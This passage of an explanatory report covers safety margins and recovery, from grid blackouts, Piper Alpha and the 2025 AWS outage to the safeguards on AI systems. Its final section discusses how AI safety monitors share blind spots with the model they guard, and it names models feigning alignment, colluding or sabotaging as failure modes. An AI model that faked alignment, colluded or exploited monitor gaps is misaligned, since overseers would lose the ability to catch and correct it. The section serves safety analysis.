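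The voltage margin was also very small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to run at up to 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* points out that generators in Spain could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. The grid could therefore be within its limits with a margin of about 1% or none. Under Portugal's limit, the same generators would have had a margin of 15 to 20 kV. Spare generating capacity could not replace this missing margin, just as the Fukushima plant's strength against shaking did not protect it from flooding.

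Engineers already knew about most elements of this failure. According to EPRI, Spain had repeatedly had high voltages before. A generator became unavailable the night before the blackout and nobody replaced it, so fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled than on any other day of 2025. The grid started the day with less protection than planned. Although the final collapse took seconds, the operators had hours to restore that protection. A replacement generator would have added some margin, but it might not have prevented the blackout, because the conventional generators already running did not control the voltage well.

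The combination was harder to foresee. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, blames overlooked interactions between the power swings and voltage stability, but also says that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls the event the first of its kind. Both descriptions can be right, because high voltage was an underappreciated danger but had never before caused a rapid chain of disconnections that blacked out part of the continental European grid.

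A reviewer who looked only for past violations on the European incident scale, the official measure of severity, could have missed two warnings. The part of ENTSO-E's final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) records that the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. This did not count as a violation because the scale includes high voltage only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds. The earlier power swings did not meet any of the scale's criteria either.

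### The dispute over responsibility

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies have drawn opposite conclusions from its final report. Red Eléctrica (2026) says the report shows no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. The company blames the power swings and generators that disconnected improperly or controlled voltage less well than the rules required. The large electricity companies' association blames Red Eléctrica for running the grid with too few conventional generators and ignoring earlier warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). The Spanish government had faulted both sides in 2025, pv magazine reported.

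The panel's technical findings fit the government's view best. The panel found that some generators did not follow the rules, but also that the voltage limit was high and that operators had to switch reactors by hand. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes that missing fault records left several generator disconnections unexplained, so some details may never be settled.

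Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, began proceedings against companies across the industry in April 2026. It said these cases did not in themselves attribute the cause of the 2025 blackout to anyone (González, *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, 2026). Red Eléctrica faces a charge of a "very serious" infringement and a fine of up to €60 million (Diário de Notícias, *Regulador espanhol culpa Red Eléctrica pelo apagão de 2025*). By December the CNMC had calculated the first penalties, for minor infringements (El Español, *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón*, 2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

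### How quickly operators have to act

Shortly before the trouble began, all three grids had passed an N-1 check or would have passed one. They then had very different amounts of time to restore the margin.

| Blackout | Time available | What the operators lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | About an hour from the first major line loss to the wider collapse | Knowledge that the line and the alarms had failed |
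| Italy, 2003 | About 15 minutes at the overload on the second line | Knowledge of the time limit, and a large enough correction |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 24 seconds from the first large disconnection to separation from France | Automatic voltage control and enough voltage margin |

NERC's 30-minute limit would not have prevented the Italian blackout, because the second line failed after 24 minutes. A safe limit has to be based on how long the weakest surviving element can last, and operators must notice the failure, choose a remedy and carry it out within that time. In the Italian case, they had about 15 minutes in total. Stopping the pumps took about five minutes, which left ten to notice and decide. Reducing imports took ten minutes, which left only five, but ETRANS did not make its call until nine minutes had passed.

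If a person cannot act in time, the operators have to reduce the flow in advance or install an automatic response. Spain's unused reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but nobody could connect them by hand in the seconds available. Automatic switching would have made that capacity part of the margin, if it reacted correctly to both the power swings and the rising voltage. A lower voltage limit would also have helped, without requiring any response during the event.

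The time allowed for restoring the margin can run out before operators notice the failure. In Ohio, the companies began to recognise the danger about 40 minutes after the first major line was lost, which was already longer than NERC's limit. An alarm system can send a regular test signal and warn operators if it stops arriving, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning. Operators who lose their alarms can still check the measurements by hand, but only if they know the alarms have failed.

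The N-1 check would also be more useful if it reported how much margin is left after the worst loss. For Cleveland and Akron at 15:05, that margin was about 150 MW. Even though the grid still complied with the rule, FirstEnergy could have compared that figure with the uncertainty in its demand forecast and decided whether to find more power or prepare to disconnect customers.

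## Carrying out the repair without causing a second failure

A quick repair shortens the time a degraded system is exposed to another failure, but the repair can also cause one. A crew may start equipment that isn't ready, or forget to reconnect a safeguard after testing it. A computer system may fail under the backlog that built up while part of it was down.

### Piper Alpha

The oil platform Piper Alpha, about 110 miles from Aberdeen in the North Sea, exploded on 6 July 1988. *Piper Alpha case history*, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' summary of the public inquiry's findings, reports that 165 of the 226 people on board died, as did two rescuers.

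The platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid that was mainly propane. One normally ran while the other was on standby, and each had a relief valve to protect it from excessive pressure. JPT's *Process safety thirty years after Piper Alpha disaster* notes that the valves were in a different part of the platform from the pumps, so someone checking a pump would not necessarily notice that its valve was missing.

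That day the crew had isolated pump A for an overhaul that had not yet begun. Under a separate permit, they had also removed its relief valve for recertification and closed the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal disc (Loss Prevention Bulletin, 2018). The valve was still off when the day shift ended at 18:00, and the crew suspended and returned the permit without telling the operations staff. At the handover, the two shifts discussed the work on the pump but not the valve. According to AIChE's *Remembering Piper Alpha* (2013), nobody had recorded the valve work in the control room log or the maintenance log either.

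At about 21:45 pump B stopped and would not restart. Liquid levels were rising and would eventually have shut down the whole platform. According to IChemE's *Piper Alpha incident summary*, the night shift knew that pump A was out for maintenance but believed the work had not started, so they restored its power and started it. Nobody had tested the blind flange for leaks, and about 30 kilograms of condensate probably escaped there within thirty seconds and exploded.

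The night shift thought they were bringing back a working spare. Pump A could indeed pump, but it no longer had its own safeguard.

This account is not certain, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived. The Loss Prevention Bulletin reports that the inquiry considered it the most likely explanation because many of the others required several improbable events in a row. But the failings in permits and handover would have been dangerous even if the leak had started elsewhere. According to the Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, found that these failings had left the operators unaware of the missing valve, and he made 106 recommendations.

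The crew also had many other jobs to keep track of, so it was risky to rely on people remembering to mention each unfinished one. *Piper Alpha lessons for life cycle safety management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) lists several small repairs from the days before the explosion, including one to a leaking pressure switch on pump B.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Emergency pumps started as designed, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier. Investigators never established whether someone had forgotten to reopen them or had closed them again later.

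Two lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The President's Commission on the accident found that staff did not systematically check the valves when shifts changed. A shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit, so another warning light would have been easy to miss.

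The operators opened the valves after about eight minutes. The delay added to the confusion but had little effect on the outcome. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system did far more harm, because it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and let cooling water drain away. The operators assumed it had shut because a light on the panel had gone off, but that meant only that the valve no longer had the electric power that opened it.

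Staff at the plant had also been tolerating a known warning sign. Procedures required them to close a backup valve if the pipe beyond the relief valve became hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature before the accident, but nobody had closed the backup valve.

Testing more often does not prevent mistakes like a valve left closed. Suppose the heated vessel's two channels each fail silently and independently, on average once every 10,000 hours, and the crew tests them every month. Chance failures leave both channels broken just under 0.2% of the time. Suppose also that one technician bypasses both channels for each test and forgets to restore them once in 200 tests. Each mistake lasts until the next test, so these mistakes disable both channels 0.5% of the time.

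Weekly testing would cut the share from chance failures to about 0.01%. The share from forgetting would stay at 0.5%, because mistakes would happen more often but not last as long. A second person who caught nine mistakes in ten would cut the share from forgetting to 0.05%.

### Permits, tags and handovers

A permit to work authorises a particular job in writing and records what the crew will isolate and what they must restore before anyone uses the equipment again. Piper Alpha used permits, but one covered the pump and another covered its valve, so the operators could not learn the state of one job from the permit for the other. A safer system links every permit to the equipment it affects, and the crew locks that equipment off with a lock that nobody can remove until the last permit is complete. The night shift would have needed a key to start pump A, and looking for it would have led them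 to the valve.

Tags are weaker than locks because they work only if people read and understand them. HSE's *Why are good communications important?*, guidance from Britain's safety regulator, warns that a sign is not a substitute for communicating and suggests backing up spoken messages in writing. At Three Mile Island, a tag hid an indicator light that mattered more than the tag's own message. A plant can avoid this by putting tags in a fixed place away from the lights, or by keeping a single board that lists everything not in its normal state.

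HSE's *Shift handover* describes a process in which the outgoing staff prepare, the two shifts exchange information, and the incoming staff check it as they take over. The regulator notes that most accidents caused by poor communication at handover involved planned maintenance. Good handovers are not enough, though. On Piper Alpha, the maintenance crew could have told the operations staff about the valve when returning the permit.

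Following these rules takes time when people are in a hurry, and it can force a shutdown. A lock on pump A would probably have led to the shutdown that the night shift was trying to avoid. A second checker may also trust the first and look less carefully, as Sagan feared extra guards would. The second checker should therefore examine the valve before seeing what the first person wrote.

### Metastable failure

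Computer services can fail during recovery even when engineers repair the original fault correctly. One cause is a metastable failure, an overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) explains how one develops. A system in a vulnerable state handles its normal load but may not recover from a temporary overload. A trigger, such as a burst of requests or a failed server, causes that overload. A sustaining effect then keeps the system overloaded, usually because the overload creates more work.

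Operators often accept a vulnerable state because it is more efficient. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, answers 90% of them. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests reach the database. They time out before the cache can store their answers, so it stays empty.

### How retries keep a server overloaded

The most common sustaining effect is the retry. A program that gets no answer within a set time sends its request again. This helps if the first request got lost, but adds work if the server is slow.

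*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives a small example. A server can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. Its queue holds up to 150 requests. Clients wait 5 seconds for an answer, then retry up to five times.

Suppose a surge brings 15 requests a second for ten minutes. The queue fills within half a minute. With 150 requests queued and the server handling 10 a second, a new request then waits 15 seconds. Its client gives up after 5 seconds, so nobody is waiting when the server answers.

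When the surge ends, clients again send only 5 new requests a second. But each can lead to six attempts, so the server may receive 5 × 6 = 30 attempts a second, three times its capacity. The queue stays full, every answer still comes too late, and the clients keep retrying. In the simulation, the server was still stuck when the run ended half an hour after the surge.

With a queue limit of 35 instead of 150, the server recovered. A request in the shorter queue waits at most about 3.5 seconds, so its client is still there to receive the answer. The server turns away the surplus requests but completes 10 useful ones a second, twice as many as arrive, so it can clear the backlog. But with the shorter queue, the server also rejects requests during brief surges that a longer queue would have absorbed.

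Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system will always recover once the trigger has gone:

normal load < normal capacity / largest possible amplification.

For this server, the amplification is six, so the guarantee applies only below 10/6, or about 1.7 requests a second. At 5 requests a second, the server has a margin of 100% by the usual formula but can still get stuck. The guarantee would require a margin of 500%. Reducing the number of retries is much cheaper than adding that much capacity. With one retry instead of five, the limit rises to 5 requests a second, which is the normal load.

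A slight change in the trigger can determine whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues tested a database that kept three copies of its data and was handling about 6,200 requests a second. They temporarily cut most of the main copy's processing power and let clients retry up to four times.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Load | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | Normal | Recovers |
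| 80% | 10 seconds | Normal | Stays overloaded |
| 80% | 9 seconds | Normal | Recovers |
| 80% | 10 seconds | About 30% lower | Recovers |

Surviving one incident is weak evidence that a system will survive a slightly worse one. In the run that failed, clients sent up to about 20,000 requests a second and got only about 600 useful answers. An engineer who had seen only the run with a 78% cut might have concluded that the database was safe.

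Effects other than retries can also keep a failure going. During a test at Twitter, a surge lengthened the queue of a core service, the longer queue filled the service's memory, and the service spent so much time clearing memory that the queue grew further. Operators cut the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but requests kept failing until the operators restarted the service.

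### The 2022 survey

Huang and colleagues searched more than 600 public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures at companies including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Spotify. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at AWS in the decade before the study were metastable failures.

Of the 18 incidents with a recorded length, 7 lasted 4 to 10 hours, the most common duration, and one lasted more than three days. Retries kept 11 of the 21 incidents going. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, triggered about 45%, and load spikes played a part in about 35%. Engineers reduced the load to recover in more than half of the cases.

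These figures do not show how common metastable failures are. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the survey would miss brief failures. The reports also vary in detail, and the researchers had to use judgement to classify them. They marked some of the 21 as only plausible. The survey is better evidence that such failures last a long time once they become serious, and that repairing the trigger is often not enough to end them.

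### Predicting metastable failures

Ordinary testing is unlikely to find these failures, because a service has too many combinations of settings and loads to try. Isaacs and colleagues start with a Markov model, like the diagram of the vessel's channels. Its states record how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to retry. In their model of the example above, the server tends to get stuck once about 40 requests are queued and at least 30 are waiting to retry. That queue length is close to a simple estimate of 50, the number of requests the server can answer before the first client gives up.

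The model takes seconds to run, so engineers can try many settings. They then check the suspicious ones in a simulation, which takes minutes, and on a dummy service running on real infrastructure, which takes hours. Only the settings that still look dangerous go into a stress test of the real service.

The Markov model's numbers can be quite inaccurate, particularly when retries multiply the work. The dummy service also reproduced the stuck state, but with a 20% higher share of retries than the simulation. The researchers had simulated at most three interdependent services and left accurate prediction of recovery times to future work. The method can find dangerous settings in a modelled service, but not dependencies that the model leaves out. The researchers published the method in May 2025, when AWS was already applying it to some of its services.

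### The AWS outage of October 2025

Five months later, AWS had a long outage in its Northern Virginia region. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates names into network addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains how DynamoDB's addresses disappeared.

Three redundant programs, each in a separate zone, kept the addresses up to date. One of them was running unusually slowly. It checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but by the time it finished, an even newer list was in use, and it replaced that list with its old one. Another of the programs then deleted the old list as obsolete, which removed every address at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October and left the records in a state that none of the three could repair. Running three programs protected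 against the loss of one, but it also made this collision possible.

Engineers identified the fault within an hour and restored all the addresses by 02:25, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began. But AWS gives the end of the outage as 14:20, almost 12 hours later. Engineers spent much of the recovery dealing with problems that followed from the original fault.

| Time on 20 October | What engineers had restored | What was still wrong |
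|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | DynamoDB's addresses | The system that manages servers was collapsing under its backlog |
| 05:28 | Server management | Network settings for new servers were starting to back up |
| 09:36 | Capacity that health checks had wrongly removed | New servers still got their network settings late |
| 10:36 | Normal delivery of network settings | Limits on requests were still in place |
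| 13:50 | Normal launches of new servers | Automatic failover was still off |
| 14:20 | The last services in AWS's stated outage period | Some Redshift data warehouses stayed unavailable until 04:05 the next day |

The server management system is part of EC2, the service that rents virtual servers to customers. It holds a lease on each physical server and has to check in with that server every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring since the outage began. Virtual servers already running were unaffected, but a physical server without a lease could not accept new ones.

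At 02:25 the system began to re-establish leases across the region. There were so many leases that attempts timed out, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. This fits the definition of a metastable failure, because the system could make no progress even though the trigger had gone.

The engineers had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation and proceeded carefully to avoid causing more trouble. After trying several other measures, they limited incoming work at 04:14 and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues. They took 1 hour and 49 minutes to find the right measures and another 1 hour and 14 minutes to carry them out. A tested procedure could have saved much of the time before 04:14.

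### How health checks removed working capacity

The backlog of network settings after 05:28 also disrupted load balancing. Load balancers share requests among many servers, and automatic health checks take faulty equipment out of service. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment was healthy. The equipment often passed its next check and returned to service, then failed again.

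This switching overloaded the checking system and delayed its results. The delays triggered an automatic response meant for the failure of a whole zone, and that response removed still more capacity. Suppose an application has 30 working servers in each of three zones and needs 60 to carry its load. If the automation wrongly removes one zone, the application has no margin left. If it removes two, the application has only half the servers it needs.

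False alarms also led to the shutdown of servers used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code. Lambda could not easily replace them because launches were still impaired. Automation in Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired, but the replacements could not start, and the affected warehouses stayed unavailable. Both services relied on EC2 for repairs, so the outage impaired their recovery as well as their normal operation.

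The customer support site failed in a different way. It moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass the account system if that system stopped responding. But the account system instead returned invalid data, which blocked legitimate customers. The Boeing 777's designers had also misjudged how a broken part would behave.

### A restoration procedure

Engineers should first limit incoming work, because a recovering system may have to handle new requests, retries and a backlog at once. In the server example, cutting new requests from 5 to below 1.7 a second guarantees recovery, but it means temporarily refusing two in three. AWS kept some limits on server launches until 13:50, more than nine hours after imposing them. Engineers can reduce the harm by choosing which work to delay. Lambda's team held back background jobs so that it could first handle requests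 that someone was waiting on.

The reduction also has to be large enough. Huang and colleagues found that engineers who do not understand the sustaining effect have trouble judging how much load to remove, which leads to long recoveries and drastic steps such as restarting servers. The Swiss grid operators had the same difficulty in 2003 when they asked Italy to cut only 300 MW.

Engineers should then restore the system in stages. Suppose a server manager can set up 100 leases a minute and abandons any attempt that takes more than five minutes. If 10,000 servers apply at once, most attempts expire in the queue. If the engineers admit 400 at a time, each group takes four minutes and all 10,000 have leases after 100 minutes. But the last group waits most of that time, even though its servers may be working properly. The operator of a disk array faces a similar trade-off when choosing how fast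 to rebuild a failed disk.

Before admitting each group, the engineers should also check the systems that will receive its work. When server management recovered at AWS, it sent a flood of changes to the network system, which slowed down within an hour. AWS now plans to limit incoming work there based on queue length.

If automation is acting on false signals, someone has to suspend it. AWS switched off automatic failover at 09:36, which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on at 14:09. For those four and a half hours, the load balancers had no automatic protection against a real zone failure. Because suspending automation creates another period of degraded operation, a named person needs to watch for real failures and have a written reminder to turn the automation back on. The regional coordinator's analyst forgot to reverse such a change before the 2003 blackout in Ohio.

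Limiting how much capacity the automation may remove is less drastic than switching the automation off. AWS is adding such a limit to its load balancers. When a zone really does fail, though, some broken equipment will stay in service longer because of the limit.

Before anyone declares the system recovered, they should check that it does its job, using evidence independent of the repair. At Three Mile Island, the light showed that the valve had lost power, but not that it had closed. At AWS, some new servers launched but had no working network connection. For a pump, the check might be a leak test, and for an online service, a real request from outside the network. An operator who restores an earlier version of an AI model also needs to test it. The check should also cover the backlog, any temporary limits and any suspended automation. All this prolongs the outage, as a leak test on Piper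 Alpha's blind flange would have done while liquid levels rose, and managers under pressure may want to skip it.

Engineers need to rehearse the procedure at full scale before an emergency, because a small test can miss this kind of collapse. In the lease example, a trial with 400 servers would finish in four minutes and show no problem. AWS already ran large-scale tests, but after the outage it began building additional ones for the recovery of server management. Such tests take a lot of equipment and staff time, and they can cause the failure they are meant to detect, as the one at Twitter did. Engineers can lower that risk by first finding the dangerous settings in a simulation, and by agreeing in advance on when to stop the test and how to shed the load.

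## Judging the margin of safeguards on AI systems

Companies that run large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use several layers of safeguards. Some layers stop customers from using a model for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. Others guard against a model acting harmfully on its own. The margin these layers provide is harder to judge than the heated vessel's, because few of the layers have a known failure rate and developers often replace the models.

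### The usual layers and what they share

A deployed model usually has four layers of protection against misuse. Its developer trains it to refuse harmful requests. Filters, which are often language models themselves, read requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Account monitoring looks for signs of misuse across everything a customer does. Access limits determine who may use the model or its riskier abilities. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists filters, access controls and a continual search for weaknesses among its protections against chemical and biological weapons in its safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

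Any of the four safeguards could stop the same attempt, but they may share causes of failure. A filter built from the same model it protects, or trained on similar examples, may misjudge the same requests. Refusal training, filters and monitoring also depend on somebody's definition of harm, so a danger missing from that definition can get past all three. Account monitoring has more information than a filter, but if it examines only the accounts the filter flags, it will miss whatever the filter misses.

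Anthropic creates another link between layers when it exempts some trusted users from its filters. If it trusts the wrong person, the access limit and the filter fail together. A designer can look for such links by listing what each layer depends on, as on the vessel.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for shared failures among alignment techniques, ways of building or training a model so that it does not cause harm. In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

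The beta-factor model gives values in between. If 5% of each safeguard's failures have a cause shared by all ten, the chance that all ten fail together is about 1 in 200. At 10% it is 1 in 100, the same as for one safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Even a small share of common causes removes nearly all of the calculated benefit, though 1 in 200 is still 20 times better than the 1 in 10 for a single safeguard.

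Dung and Mai then examined seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favours the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up better than its teacher.
- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.
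- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, then uses the results to train a stronger one.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.

They checked each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail.

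| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs so much that developers skip it | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models pretend to be aligned from early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
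| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking a task is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

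The techniques that are cheapest to use share the most failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same six, and human feedback has five of those six. Dung and Mai explain that all three rely on the standard way of training language models, and conclude that using only these techniques carries high risk.

Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which they say prevents almost all the failure modes. The two techniques still share the last failure mode in the table, and nobody had shown that debate works in a highly capable general model. Representation engineering and Scientist AI are the only pair with no shared failure modes, even counting the unclear entries. But they expect a Scientist AI to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private companies are unlikely to build one.

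They also advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 1 time in 10. If a second safeguard also fails 1 time in 10, but fails on half the occasions when the first does, both fail together 1 time in 20. If the second instead fails 1 time in 5, independently of the first, both fail together 1 time in 50.

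The paper describes its analysis as exploratory, and the analysis is theoretical. It counts a technique as prone to a failure mode if the chance of failing that way is non-negligible, so two techniques can share a failure mode and still rarely fail together. The table therefore can't supply a value of β. It is also inconsistent with the paper's text in places. For example, in the text iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but the table marks it as prone to neither. The seven techniques do not include filters, account monitoring or access limits, so the results cover only part of the protection on a deployed model.

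### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several studies have measured how often different models fail together, mostly on exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used answers from two public leaderboards. On one, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%.

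Models from the same company agreed more often when they were wrong, but so did more accurate models from different companies. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still fail together less often than two poor ones. Shared mistakes are more worrying when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers.

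Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They ran 38 models five times on ten sets of test questions. For each of the 703 pairs, they used the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect from chance and tempting answers. They also measured the similarity of each pair's writing by compressing the two models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts, since texts with shared patterns compress better together.

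Pairs of models with the most similar writing scored 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum possible. Pairs with the most different writing scored 0.09, so even they agreed more than expected. Choosing models that write differently might reduce shared failures, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether it makes a combined system more reliable. Total agreement, without the adjustment for expected agreement, also matters for a safeguard, because a request that every filter misses gets through whether the filters resemble each other or the request is hard to judge.

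Voting among models helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority vote would be right more than 99% of the time. At least one of the 15 real models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which one. A set of filters could act on a warning from any one of them, but this would cause more false alarms.

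Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, although that range comes from earlier work on other questions. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 53% at 0.2.

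The most direct evidence about safeguards comes from *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), which tested seven monitors on 647 harmful requests. Each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for requests the model refused as for requests it answered. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed requests together more often than they would if their misses were independent.

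A monitor's overall score can be misleading when the monitor tends to miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a monitor catches 81 of those 90 but only 3 of the 10 that the model answers. Seven requests then get past both layers. The monitor catches 84% overall, so an engineer who assumed the two layers fail independently would expect only one or two to get through.

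### Margins in developers' safety frameworks

A developer's safety framework sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what safeguards it would then need. Tests can understate those abilities, because users may later find better ways to instruct the model or connect it to new tools. Further training can also make the model more capable before the next test. A framework therefore needs a margin between the test result and the level of ability it treats as dangerous.

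Anthropic's rules once expressed this allowance as a number. The table shows how the rules changed. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better algorithms.

| | 2023 version | October 2024 version | Version in force from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below a danger threshold | A 6× buffer | Informal estimates of how further progress would affect the model's abilities | No fixed gap; developers should make a strong argument for safety |
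| When to assess again | After three months | After a 4× increase in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training | Every 3 to 6 months, plus an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | A commitment to delay only in certain circumstances, such as a clear lead over competitors |

Anthropic dropped the 6× buffer because "the science of evaluations is not currently mature enough" to set a precise one. It lengthened the testing interval because testing every three months left teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. It also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and asked testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary.

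A fixed buffer makes it possible to check whether the testing interval is short enough. If a model would become dangerous at six times its present effective compute, and the company tests again after a fourfold increase, effective compute could still grow by a factor of 1.5 after that test before reaching the dangerous level. If the company doesn't state its buffer, nobody outside it can make this calculation.

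Every version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy before February 2026 included the commitment to pause, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that a careful developer who stopped alone would let less careful ones set the pace. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under those recommendations, a developer "should make a strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage" that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

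OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* promises to "incorporate appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Because people may find ways to get more out of a model after testing, it treats a single round of tests "as a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" on the model's abilities. It also describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the company could not rule this out, even without direct evidence.

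OpenAI applied this last allowance in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. This kind of margin usefully grows with uncertainty. If the danger threshold is 80 points on some test and a model scores 60, a test accurate to within 10 points rules out danger, while one accurate to within 25 does not. But OpenAI decides by "holistic judgment" how much evidence is enough, so its staff can make the margin as large or as small as they want.

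Unlike NASA's researchers, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic bases the size of its safety margin on a record of past surprises. Critics also object to the lack of firm commitments. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch complains that OpenAI's 2025 rules generally did not specify how sure the company had to be that its safeguards worked. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls Anthropic's new rules a plan of action that depends on trust.

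Anthropic is right that nobody could justify a factor of 6 precisely. But the factor of 1.5 for airliners also came from experience, and it is useful partly because a regulator can check whether a wing meets it, while an outsider can't check a "strong argument" as easily. Anthropic's policy partly makes up for this by requiring outside review of some of its risk reports, including when one covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version leaves out important evidence.

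Anthropic has also begun to use time as a margin. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

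Amodei called the six-week training delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That comparison measures how much ground the company could lose to competitors, but the safeguards may need more or less than six weeks. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

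### Whether engineering margin ratios carry over

Engineers can multiply a calculated risk by one of NASA's margin ratios, which range from 0 to 9, to find how much risk to add. To use these ratios for an AI model, a developer would first need to calculate the model's risk through a full analysis. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly describe the risk in words or sort it into tiers, which doesn't provide a number to multiply.

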